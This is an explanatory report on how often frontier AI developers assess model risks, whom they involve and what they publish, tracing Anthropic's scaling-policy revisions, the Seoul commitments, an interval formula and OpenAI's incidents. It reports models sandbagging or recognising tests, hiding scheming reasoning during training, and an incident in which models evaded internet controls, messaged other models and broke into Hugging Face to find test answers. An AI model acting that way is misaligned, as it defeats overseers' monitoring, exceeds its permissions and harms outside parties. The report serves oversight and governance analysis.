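# How Often Frontier AI Models Are Assessed, Who Outside the Developer Is Involved, and What Developers Should Report

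## What is being assessed, and why do outside readers depend on the developer's account?

Frontier AI risk assessment means judging whether the most capable AI models could cause severe harm, and how likely that is. The companies that train the models do most of it themselves. They test a model, decide whether its safeguards are good enough, release it or hold it back, and publish an account of what they did. Many also promise to repeat the assessment and to involve people from outside the company. The practice started voluntarily in 2023, and laws in California and the European Union now cover parts of it.

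### Frontier models and the risks in question

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and summarising a contract. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides on its use and release, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. An assessment can cover either one, and a reader needs to know which, because a system's filter can hide an ability that the model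 still has.

Developers' policies on severe risk cover a small part of what can go wrong with AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three companies above, reserves such policies for harms that meet four conditions. The model must add risk beyond what existing tools such as search engines already allow, the damage must be very large, there must be a credible path to it, and it must happen too fast or be too permanent to put right. Nobody has fixed a number for "very large", but the Forum mentions tens of billions of dollars and points to the UK's National Risk Register, in which more than 1,000 deaths is a catastrophe.

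Three risks appear in most of the policies. The first is that a model helps someone make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets its lower threshold at significant help to people with an undergraduate science degree, and a higher one at a model that can stand in for the few experts able to design a new weapon. The second is that a model lets less skilled people break into critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. The third is that models automate AI research. If they do the work of a developer's own scientists, progress may speed up so much that the other dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

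Some policies also cover loss of control, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where heavily used models could tamper with the training of their successors or with evidence about their own safety. Bengio and colleagues name other harms that get less attention, such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery.

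### Tests and judgements

An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well safeguards restrain it, and usually yields a score. METR, a research organisation that also tests models, compares twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The paper quotes a simple example from xAI, which would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions.

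A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely and how severe harm is. It depends on evaluation results, but also on who might misuse the model, what else they would need, and whether the safeguards would stop them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get from evaluation results to a risk assessment. The developer first states how much risk is tolerable, for example a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then breaks the path to that harm into steps and asks experts what test result would indicate a given rise in the probability of each step. For example, experts might be asked which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. Finally, the developer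 sets how strong the safeguards must be once a model reaches that result. In early 2025 Campos and colleagues found no developer that stated its tolerance in this way. Without such a statement, the developer decides for itself which scores are acceptable, and outsiders have a hard time following its reasoning.

A developer's judgement of risk can also change for reasons that test scores don't capture. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from its earlier rating of "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

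### Where an assessment can fall in a model's life

Training a frontier model begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Much of a risk assessment can be done before pre-training, when there is no model to test. Campos and colleagues want developers to set their risk tolerance, map the paths to harm and predict the safeguards they will need before the final training run. Developers would then measure the model later and red-team it, which means having people attack it to find dangers nobody foresaw.

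During training, the developer saves versions of the model, known as checkpoints, and can test any of them. Then, in post-training, the developer refines the model with examples, feedback and rewards, usually alternating between training and testing until satisfied with the results. So a checkpoint tested partway through differs from the model people eventually use, and may be weaker.

The next stage, often before any release, is internal deployment, when the company's own staff start to use the model. Bengio and colleagues note that leading developers have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. An assessment at public release therefore comes late for some risks. A thief can steal a model from the company's servers before any customer has seen it, and a model that sabotages research can do so as soon as researchers rely on it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier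 of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes an assessment at this earlier point. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that, based on tests of the unreleased model Astra and expert assessments, it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its policy.

At release, the developer can assess the whole product, including its filters and monitoring. The product keeps changing afterwards as the developer fine-tunes the model again, connects it to new tools, or lets it use more computing power on each answer, which can raise its performance without further training. An assessment can therefore go out of date even if the model itself has not changed.

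The assessment interval is the time between one risk assessment and the next. Some developers tie the next assessment to a trigger, a condition they set in advance. It can be a date, a stage of development, an event such as an incident, or an amount of computing power. If it is an amount of computing power, they may count effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. A training run with twice the computing power and methods three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. Bengio and colleagues report that computing power for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and give a rough estimate that efficiency grows two- to sixfold a year. Together, these rates mean effective compute grows ten- to thirtyfold a year.

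### Elicitation

A model's score depends on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out its full ability. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may score low on a plain test of weapons knowledge because it refuses to answer, even though anyone who gets round the training could still obtain that knowledge. Testers therefore fine-tune the model to stop refusing and train it on tasks like those in the test. They also give it tools, such as a web browser, and add software ("scaffolding") that lets it plan and work in steps.

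Developers do not always elicit a model's capabilities well. In an October 2024 entry reviewing its first year under its own policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques. These included best-of-N, where the model gets several attempts and the best one counts, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in writing before it answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, but readers could not check that from the scores alone. OpenAI's policy, which METR quotes, treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do.

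Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some perform worse when they are being evaluated, a pattern researchers call sandbagging. A finding of "no dangerous capability" depends on how well evaluators looked for one, and more effort may not overcome sandbagging.

### The documents a reader may meet

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks. Under most frameworks, if a model reaches a certain capability, the developer will apply certain safeguards or stop. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness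 Framework as the foundation.

A developer publishes a system card with a particular model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. For most readers, the card is the main source on what the developer did, as opposed to what it planned.

In a risk report, a developer argues how much risk remains, across its models or for one of them. Anthropic explains in one such report that its system cards assess the models, particularly for dangerous capabilities, while the risk report also examines safeguards and security controls. Anthropic's policy also requires the report to state whether the models' benefits justify the risk. The company's own experts draft the report, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Anthropic redacts some information from the public version, which it may do to obey the law, to protect trade secrets or people's privacy, or to keep dangerous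 details from spreading. It has promised to disclose each redaction and to try to give a brief reason.

Other reports go to governments and never reach the public. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, discusses a promise that companies made in 2024 to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, more detail than they publish. A security agency may then know much about a model that a university researcher does not, so the researcher cannot judge the model or the agency's assessment of it.

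### From the first framework to Seoul

METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy matched levels of capability with safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The British government encouraged other developers to publish their safety policies before an international summit on 1 and 2 November, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December (OpenAI, 2023).

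On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on this approach.

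The Seoul text is loose on timing and outside involvement. The companies undertook to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training", but they set no interval between assessments. They also undertook to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company that involves none of them can meet this commitment by saying so.

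### What an outsider cannot check

The developer knows what went into the training data, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues write that much of this stays inside the company, and that building a comparable model to find out would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An outsider can buy access to the released product, but that version has refusals and filters switched on, and it is available only after the developer has decided to release it.

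The developer also chooses when to assess a model, whom to involve and what to report, and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues know of no established mechanism for validating that decision before release. They add that a company which delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Developers aren't necessarily dishonest, and some secrecy is plainly right, since a detailed account of a weapons test could help someone who intends harm. But outside readers may be unable to tell from a published statement whether the developer was careful, because a careless one could publish the same statement.

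Two such sentences are "we test regularly" and "we consulted external experts". The Frontier Model Forum nearly combines them when it writes that developers "regularly engage with external stakeholders across academia, government, and industry", and lists forums, conferences, workshops and partnerships. This is reasonable in a general survey of an industry, but it would provide almost no evidence about a particular model.

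"We test regularly" is true of a company that runs an automatic quiz on every checkpoint with no elicitation, and of one that spends six weeks a year with a team of biologists trying to elicit the most harmful output its best model can produce. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know the test dates, the model version, how much effort went into the test and what result would have changed the company's plans. OpenAI's notice about Astra supplied some of this: a date, a named model, a type of risk and a conclusion.

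"External experts" is an even broader term. An external stakeholder is any person or body outside the developer that has relevant knowledge, has authority over the risk, or may bear its consequences. This includes a virologist, a regulator and the residents of a city whose water supply a cyberattack could shut off. An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model or reviews the developer's risk assessment. An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator with access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. A developer can say it consulted experts whether they had a conversation at a workshop or spent a month inside the company. When Anthropic names METR as an outside tester in its system card, readers can ask METR what it saw. But even a famous name proves little unless the developer also reports what access the experts had and what it did with their advice.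 It is hard to say whether a company that reports only that it consulted external experts has kept its Seoul promise, because the signatories never settled how much explanation the word "how" requires.

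## How often do developers say they assess their models, and do they?

Anthropic promises to publish a risk report covering its models every three to six months, and to analyse an unusually capable new model sooner. Microsoft's framework sets a six-month interval, and at least one other developer's framework sets no interval. Anthropic published its second report within the promised time, but the publication date gives little indication of when the testing took place.

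### Four kinds of trigger

A developer can tie its next assessment to the calendar, effective compute, a stage of development or an event. Anthropic has used all four. Three are in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the compute trigger is from an earlier version (2025).

| Trigger | Anthropic's wording | Version | Models it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | 3.4, July 2026, current | All public models and the riskiest internal ones |
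| Effective compute | "4x or more in Effective Compute" | 2.2, May 2025, replaced February 2026 | New and existing models |
| Stage of development | "When we publicly deploy a model" that is significantly more capable | 3.4, July 2026, current | Public models |
| Event | "Within 30 days of determining that we have an internally deployed model" with significantly greater risks | 3.4, July 2026, current | Internal models |

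The calendar trigger is the easiest for an outsider to check, since anyone can count the months between two reports. Under version 3.4, each report describes Anthropic's models as they stood on a "coverage date", which can fall up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic takes the full six months between reports, the latest public account can be about seven months old by the time the next one appears. Anthropic may add newer information to a report but does not guarantee that it will be complete.

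Anthropic tied testing to effective compute, a measure of how much stronger a model has become. It counted a fourfold increase if a new model did as well on relevant tasks as the old one would have done with four times the training compute. Anthropic planned to track this during pre-training, on a mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. The measure missed gains that come after pre-training, such as those from fine-tuning and better tools, so Anthropic added a second limit of six months' worth of such improvements. It used calendar time because it had no better way to measure them.

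At the growth rates that Bengio and colleagues report, effective compute quadruples in roughly seven months if it grows tenfold a year (log 4 / log 10 ≈ 0.60 of a year) and roughly five if it grows thirtyfold (log 4 / log 30 ≈ 0.41). So for the largest models, the two halves of Anthropic's old rule would have required assessments about equally often.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called for tests at every doubling of compute, which on the same assumptions means every two and a half to three and a half months. In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase, or about every six to nine months, and also after every three months of fine-tuning. These conversions assume smooth growth, but companies scale up in jumps. One very large training run can pass several fourfold steps, so a compute trigger only helps if the developer tests checkpoints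 during the run.

Anthropic's current policy ties new analyses to public release, and requires one only if the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks the company has already analysed in public. Version 2.2 used a similar phrase, "notably more capable", and defined it numerically as the fourfold increase or the six months. The current phrase has no numerical definition, so Anthropic decides case by case.

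The event trigger covers models that the public never sees, which release-based testing misses. Once Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose risks well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The risks are misalignment in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. But the policy sets no deadline for making that determination, so a company that was slow to examine an internal model could leave it unassessed for months without breaking this promise.

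The regular risk reports give some protection here. They must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. They must also discuss whether decisions to deploy such models internally between reports still appear reasonable. This helps with accountability, but by then staff may have been using the model for months.

### Anthropic's interval, from 2023 to 2026

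Anthropic keeps its old policies online with a changelog, so readers can trace how a single promise has changed. The first policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, tied testing to a multiple of effective compute and to a limit of three months. The tests were also meant to leave a buffer between the current model and the danger level, equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute. If a company tests at every fourfold increase, a sixfold buffer would keep a model that passes one test below the danger level until the next, with some room to spare.

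Anthropic had trouble with both parts. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. The delay hardly matters in itself, and the company said its teams had used the time to bring out more of the model's abilities, which improved the tests. Anthropic also disclosed that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

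Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 15 October 2024, raised the time limit from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic explains in its changelog that the three-month cadence had pushed teams to run frequent evaluations instead of testing more comprehensively and improving their methods. This seems plausible if elicitation is hard and slow, and a rushed test that misses a dangerous ability is worse than a careful one that arrives a little late. Still, Anthropic was relaxing a deadline that it had itself found inconvenient, and outsiders had no way to check whether the extra three months went into better tests.

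The process in version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, had two steps. Anthropic first made a preliminary check of whether a model had passed either limit, the fourfold increase or the six months. If the model had passed neither, no further testing was necessary, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could still order it.

If the model had passed a limit, Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment. Staff mapped the most likely routes to harm and tested the model for the skills each route would require, using as much elicitation as a realistic attacker could manage. They then informally forecast how much the results would rise before the next round with further training and elicitation. This forecast served the same purpose as the buffer in the first policy, without implying as much precision.

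Anthropic wrote that this testing and the decision that followed should "ideally" end within about a month. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it and strengthen its safeguards. Where a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also shorten the interval by allowing less than a fourfold increase in training until stronger safeguards were in place. This was sensible, because a fixed interval is riskiest for a model already close to the threshold.

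On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, replacing the compute multiple and the six-month limit on post-training improvements with a risk report every three to six months. In its post on the rewrite, Anthropic argued that testing models against preset capability levels was far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

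That is a good argument for a report that considers test results alongside safeguards and the ways an attack might happen, but a weaker one for removing the compute trigger. A company can test at every fourfold increase in compute and still weigh the results in a broader report. Anthropic gave no specific reason in the post for dropping the trigger.

The rewrite also moved Anthropic's deadlines from testing to publication. The new promise is easier to check because outsiders can see when a report is published but not when a model is tested. But the company could meet it by testing at any point before a report is due, while the old rule was meant to ensure that a model was tested as it grew.

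The policy kept changing after the rewrite, with five versions taking effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, less than the maximum interval between two reports. Version 3.3, in May, revised the rules for the extra analyses of individual models. Version 3.4, in July, introduced the 30-day coverage period. Anthropic wanted risk reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay useful for several months. It thought this would be easier if writers did not have to add very recent developments at short notice. Version 3.4 was still the latest listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

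### Scoring the promised frequency

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The work was carried out at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. One criterion covers how often companies commit to evaluating their models, and requires both an interval in compute and an interval in time. Microsoft scored 75% for a six-month interval that it did not link to compute. Another framework scored 0% because it gave neither interval.

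The argument for asking for both is the same as for Anthropic's old rule. Assessing at compute intervals catches models that become much stronger in training, and assessing at time intervals catches improvements made afterwards. With only a six-month interval, a company could assess its models in January, train a far larger one in February and not assess it until July, unless another part of its policy required an earlier test. Giving 75% for the time interval alone therefore seems a little generous.

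When Stelling and colleagues published their scores in December 2025, Anthropic's policy had both intervals. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the policy, keeping only the calendar interval and applying it to reports. This moved the policy closer to Microsoft's on this criterion, although Anthropic's new reports cover more than its old tests did.

A high score on this criterion is weak evidence of what a developer actually does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, and that they assessed whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A developer might test every week without stating an interval, or state two precise intervals and miss both. Stating an interval still helps, because people can notice when the developer misses it. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases like "as appropriate" for significant actions, which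 may be too vague for anyone to tell whether the developer has kept its commitment.

The paper also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. It recommends changelogs so that outsiders can tell a reasonable correction from a retreat. Anthropic's changelog does this for the move from three months to six, recording both the change and the reason. For version 3.0, it only links to the separate post, leaving the removal of the compute trigger unexplained.

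### Anthropic's record

In May 2025, Anthropic published what it later called a "proto-Risk Report", describing the safeguards it had just activated against chemical and biological weapons. The first full Risk Report followed about nine months later. The delay did not break a promise, because the policy then in force set deadlines for testing but not for reports of that kind. The main documents with known dates in 2026 were published closer together.

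| Date in 2026 | Document | Days since the one above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | |
| 24 February | First Risk Report | 14 |
| 7 April | System card for Claude Mythos Preview | 42 |
| By 25 June | System card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At most 79 |
| 14 August | Second Risk Report | At least 50 |

The right test of the three-to-six-month promise is the time between the two Risk Reports. Anthropic linked to the first in its post of 24 February, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on the second on 14 August, 171 days later. That is a little over five and a half months, so Anthropic was ten days inside its six-month limit. The second report had a coverage date of 15 July, 30 days before publication, which is the longest lag the policy allows. Anthropic had introduced that allowance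 only a week before the coverage date.

Anthropic also kept a more specific promise, made when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It had found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and the judgement had become more subjective than it wanted. Anthropic published the report on Opus 4.6 in February and later a similar one on Mythos Preview, about whether that model might act on its own in ways that lead to serious harm.

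The August report shows why it matters that some assessments don't depend on a release. It covered an internal model called "Model 2", which Axios described as apparently more powerful than Mythos and which Anthropic did not plan to release. If Anthropic had assessed models only for public launch, outsiders might have learned nothing about it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz highlighted a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, on which Mythos 5 had scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. He also thought that a month between the coverage date and publication had become quite a long delay, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier.

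The outside check took longer. METR published its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, 83 days after the report and 113 days after the coverage date. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public learned of this possibility four days before Anthropic announced its next pair of models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Announcements*).

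Readers can't tell from these dates when Anthropic did the testing. A system card published on launch day may describe tests run that week or months before, on the final model or an earlier checkpoint. It may also rely on older judgements. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic explained its higher rating of alignment risk by citing the August Risk Report, which described the company's position in July.

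The order of events inside the company is just as hard to reconstruct. The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on a review process before internal deployment, which is the right stage for such a review. But to know whether the review came in time for a particular model, a reader would need to know when the review ended and when staff first used the model. OpenAI did give a date for its conclusion about Astra.

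Published documents can also change while keeping their original date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview carries corrections from the day after publication, including one to its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. On 25 June Anthropic made a more important correction to the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, changing the alignment risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. Someone who had read only the original summary would have seen no change when the company raised its rating to "low" in August. Anthropic lists these corrections in a changelog, but readers have to look there to find them.

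The only late assessment described here, which overran by three days in 2024, is public because Anthropic disclosed it. Nobody could have worked it out from release dates. Anthropic partly addresses this problem in its current policy by promising to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer with access to internal records could compare the date of a test with the date a model went into use, which would be much better evidence than a list of publication dates.

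Anthropic's promise of regular risk reports has become more important since the end of November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. System cards accompany releases, so a pause may mean fewer of them, even if Anthropic continues to train and use stronger models internally. The risk reports are due regardless of releases, and the next one, counting from 14 August, is due by the middle of February 2027.

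## How often would be often enough?

An assessment interval is short enough if the developer learns that a model is nearing a dangerous capability while there is still time to act. Under plausible assumptions, that means about six months, or less than two and a half months if progress becomes twice as fast. The right interval changes as models approach the danger level, so no fixed schedule suits every model. No schedule helps if the developer waits until release to test a model that its staff are already using.

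### Working out the interval

Suppose a developer tests its best model and finds it D points below the level at which it would be dangerous. The test may be wrong by up to E points, so the true distance could be as small as D − E. If the developer's models improve by r points a month, they could cover that distance in (D − E)/r months. The developer also needs L months to respond, for instance by tightening security or building a filter. The interval T, in months, must therefore satisfy:

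T < (D − E)/r − L

This can be tried out on the Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The index combines many benchmarks into a single score. The best models' scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for recent leading models extend roughly two or three points either side of the score. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, differ by a little more than ten points.

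If D = 10, E = 2 and L = 1, growth of 14 points a year (about 1.17 a month) gives an interval of (10 − 2)/1.17 − 1, or about 5.9 months. If growth doubles to 28 points a year, the interval falls to about 2.4 months. The table varies one number at a time.

| Case | D | E | Growth per year | L | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 2 | 14 | 1 | 5.9 months |
| Growth doubles | 10 | 2 | 28 | 1 | 2.4 months |
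| Growth before reasoning models | 10 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 15 months |
| Model closer to the danger level | 5 | 2 | 14 | 1 | 1.6 months |
| Slower response | 10 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 3.9 months |
| Test misses six more points | 10 | 8 | 14 | 1 | 0.7 months |

These numbers are only an illustration. Developers define danger levels by what a model could help someone do, not by a score on Epoch AI's index, so nobody can say whether a given model is ten points away from one. Skill at hacking or biology may also grow faster or slower than the index. The calculation is still useful because a developer has to state its assumptions to do it. A company that chooses a six-month interval is implicitly assuming something about all four quantities, and outsiders can dispute those assumptions once they see them.

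Doubling the growth rate cuts the interval by more than half, because the response still takes a month. The faster case is worth taking seriously. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe a possible feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, which in turn produces better AI systems. They say that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could dampen the effect, but think at least some acceleration is plausible.

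The response may take longer than one month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's critical cyber capabilities 25 days after the company had said it could not rule them out, and that time went only to establishing what the model could do. If a full response takes three months and growth has doubled, the interval is about 13 days, and no developer could do a thorough assessment that often. Developers would then be sensible to prepare safeguards in advance, which shortens L.

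The interval also shrinks as a model improves. In the starting case it reaches zero when the measured distance is about 3.2 points. At that point the developer should start strengthening its safeguards without waiting for another test. A fixed six-month interval is therefore shorter than necessary for a model far below the danger level and too long for one close to it.

### Sudden jumps and weak tests

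The formula works only if progress is fairly steady, and sometimes it isn't. In August 2024 OpenAI's best model on Epoch AI's index was a version of GPT-4o, at 129 points. Five weeks later the company released o1-mini, at just under 137. Older kinds of model had been improving by six points a year, so a developer relying on that trend would have expected a gain of less than one point in those weeks. It would have calculated an interval of 15 months, then used up almost all of its eight-point margin in just over a month. These are release dates, and progress inside OpenAI was probably smoother, but that helps only a developer that tests during development.

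Another surprise of this size is well within Epoch AI's forecast. By late 2026, the top of its 90% range for the next record model is about six points above the trend line, or five months of normal progress. An index that averages many benchmarks may also hide a sharper jump in one dangerous skill. Chan and colleagues warn that if AI speeds up research, a single decision to develop the next model could bring a much larger jump than it would today.

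Poor elicitation is a different problem because the formula treats E as a known margin, and a tester who fails to bring out a model's full ability doesn't know how much is missing. Weak elicitation also makes a model look safer than it is. If it hides six points on top of the usual two, the safe interval in the starting case drops from almost six months to about three weeks. Repeating the same weak test more often would not help, because it would probably give the same wrong result each time.

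Some evidence suggests that this error is growing. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that signs of models recognising a test rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, points out that a model able to deceive and to recognise a test could look harmless during evaluation and behave differently afterwards. An E of two points measured on ordinary benchmarks may therefore be far too small for a test of whether a model would misbehave. For some risks, a developer would gain more from spending an extra month on a better test than from running the old one a month sooner.

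### Turning a compute trigger into time

A compute trigger also implies a time interval. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, it takes ln k / ln g years to grow k-fold. At tenfold growth a year, the low end of the range from Bengio and colleagues' figures, a trigger set at fourfold growth would be reached about every seven months.

At the current pace, models gain a little over eight points on Epoch AI's index in seven months, which would use up the whole margin in the starting case and leave no time to respond. To match the 5.9-month interval, a developer whose effective compute grows tenfold a year would need to set its trigger at about threefold growth instead of fourfold. This estimate is rough, since nobody has shown that a given increase in compute always produces the same gain in points.

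The bigger weakness of a compute trigger is that it misses gains from fine-tuning and better tools, which is why Anthropic once paired it with a time limit. It also misses gains from letting a model work longer on each problem. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Campos and colleagues, gives the example of increasing the amount of text a model can take in at once. A model that never learned some piece of dangerous biology in training may still help with it if a user can supply a stack of papers. This creates a new path to harm without any change in training compute.

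*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that a frontier system's capabilities depend on context, prompting, tools and the other systems around it, and that this is partly why methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A developer could adjust its measure of effective compute for capability gains from these factors, but would need to test the model to know how large the gains were.

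UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests a wider set of triggers for testing. The first is a model beating the previous best on general benchmarks, during or after training. The second is a significant change to a released system, such as new tools, longer inputs or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. The third is an advance elsewhere that lets users get more out of a model. This last trigger is the hardest to apply, because the developer has to watch other people's research as well as its own, but it covers improvements that a compute trigger cannot.

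### Why testing at release is too late

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The models got round the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) said that the most capable of them was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. A developer that assessed models only before release would not have assessed this one.

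Warning signs appeared weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model left the first unauthorised message for other models on 12 May, during training. An OpenAI team noticed such messages in late May, along with internet access that the company had not allowed. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the messages were, and testing resumed. The break-in followed on 11 July, 60 days after the first message. A company that assesses its models every three months could have missed all of these events.

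A compute trigger might not have required a new assessment either, because OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had already released, and training compute may not have grown enough. The incident involved models using an extremely large amount of reasoning on tasks they seemed unable to solve. OpenAI later found that running the model with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. Results for the released product would therefore have been a poor measure of the danger inside the company.

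The incident happened during a test of hacking skills, so testing those skills more often would not have been enough. OpenAI needed to assess beforehand whether the models would stay within their limits, whether the isolation would hold if they didn't, and whether anyone was watching. It had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. No assessment schedule is frequent enough to catch a danger that develops in a day, but an assessment can confirm that the monitoring is on before the model starts work.

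This strengthens the case for assessing a model before internal deployment. Even that may be too late if "deployment" means the day staff begin everyday use, because the prototype was still a research model when it caused harm. It would be better to assess a model before it first gets tools in an environment from which it might reach other systems. Testing during training may also catch signs that a model is secretly pursuing its own aims. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), drawing on work by Apollo Research, explains that these signs can increase during training and then disappear from view, as the model stops writing such reasoning down or learns to phrase it innocently. Testing only the finished model may therefore miss them.

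OpenAI has since changed its approach along these lines. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. It also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI is still working on a framework to make this a rule.

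### When outside assessors could come

The same timing problem arises when outsiders carry out the assessments. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, examine it for embedded evaluators by comparing a permanent presence with four ways of timing visits.

| Timing | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc, when the developer chooses | Easy to arrange, and useful for trying out new methods | Leaves long gaps, and the developer may choose moments when it expects good results |
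| Periodic, on a fixed schedule | Makes it possible to compare results over time and check earlier fixes | May miss the riskiest moments, and the developer can prepare |
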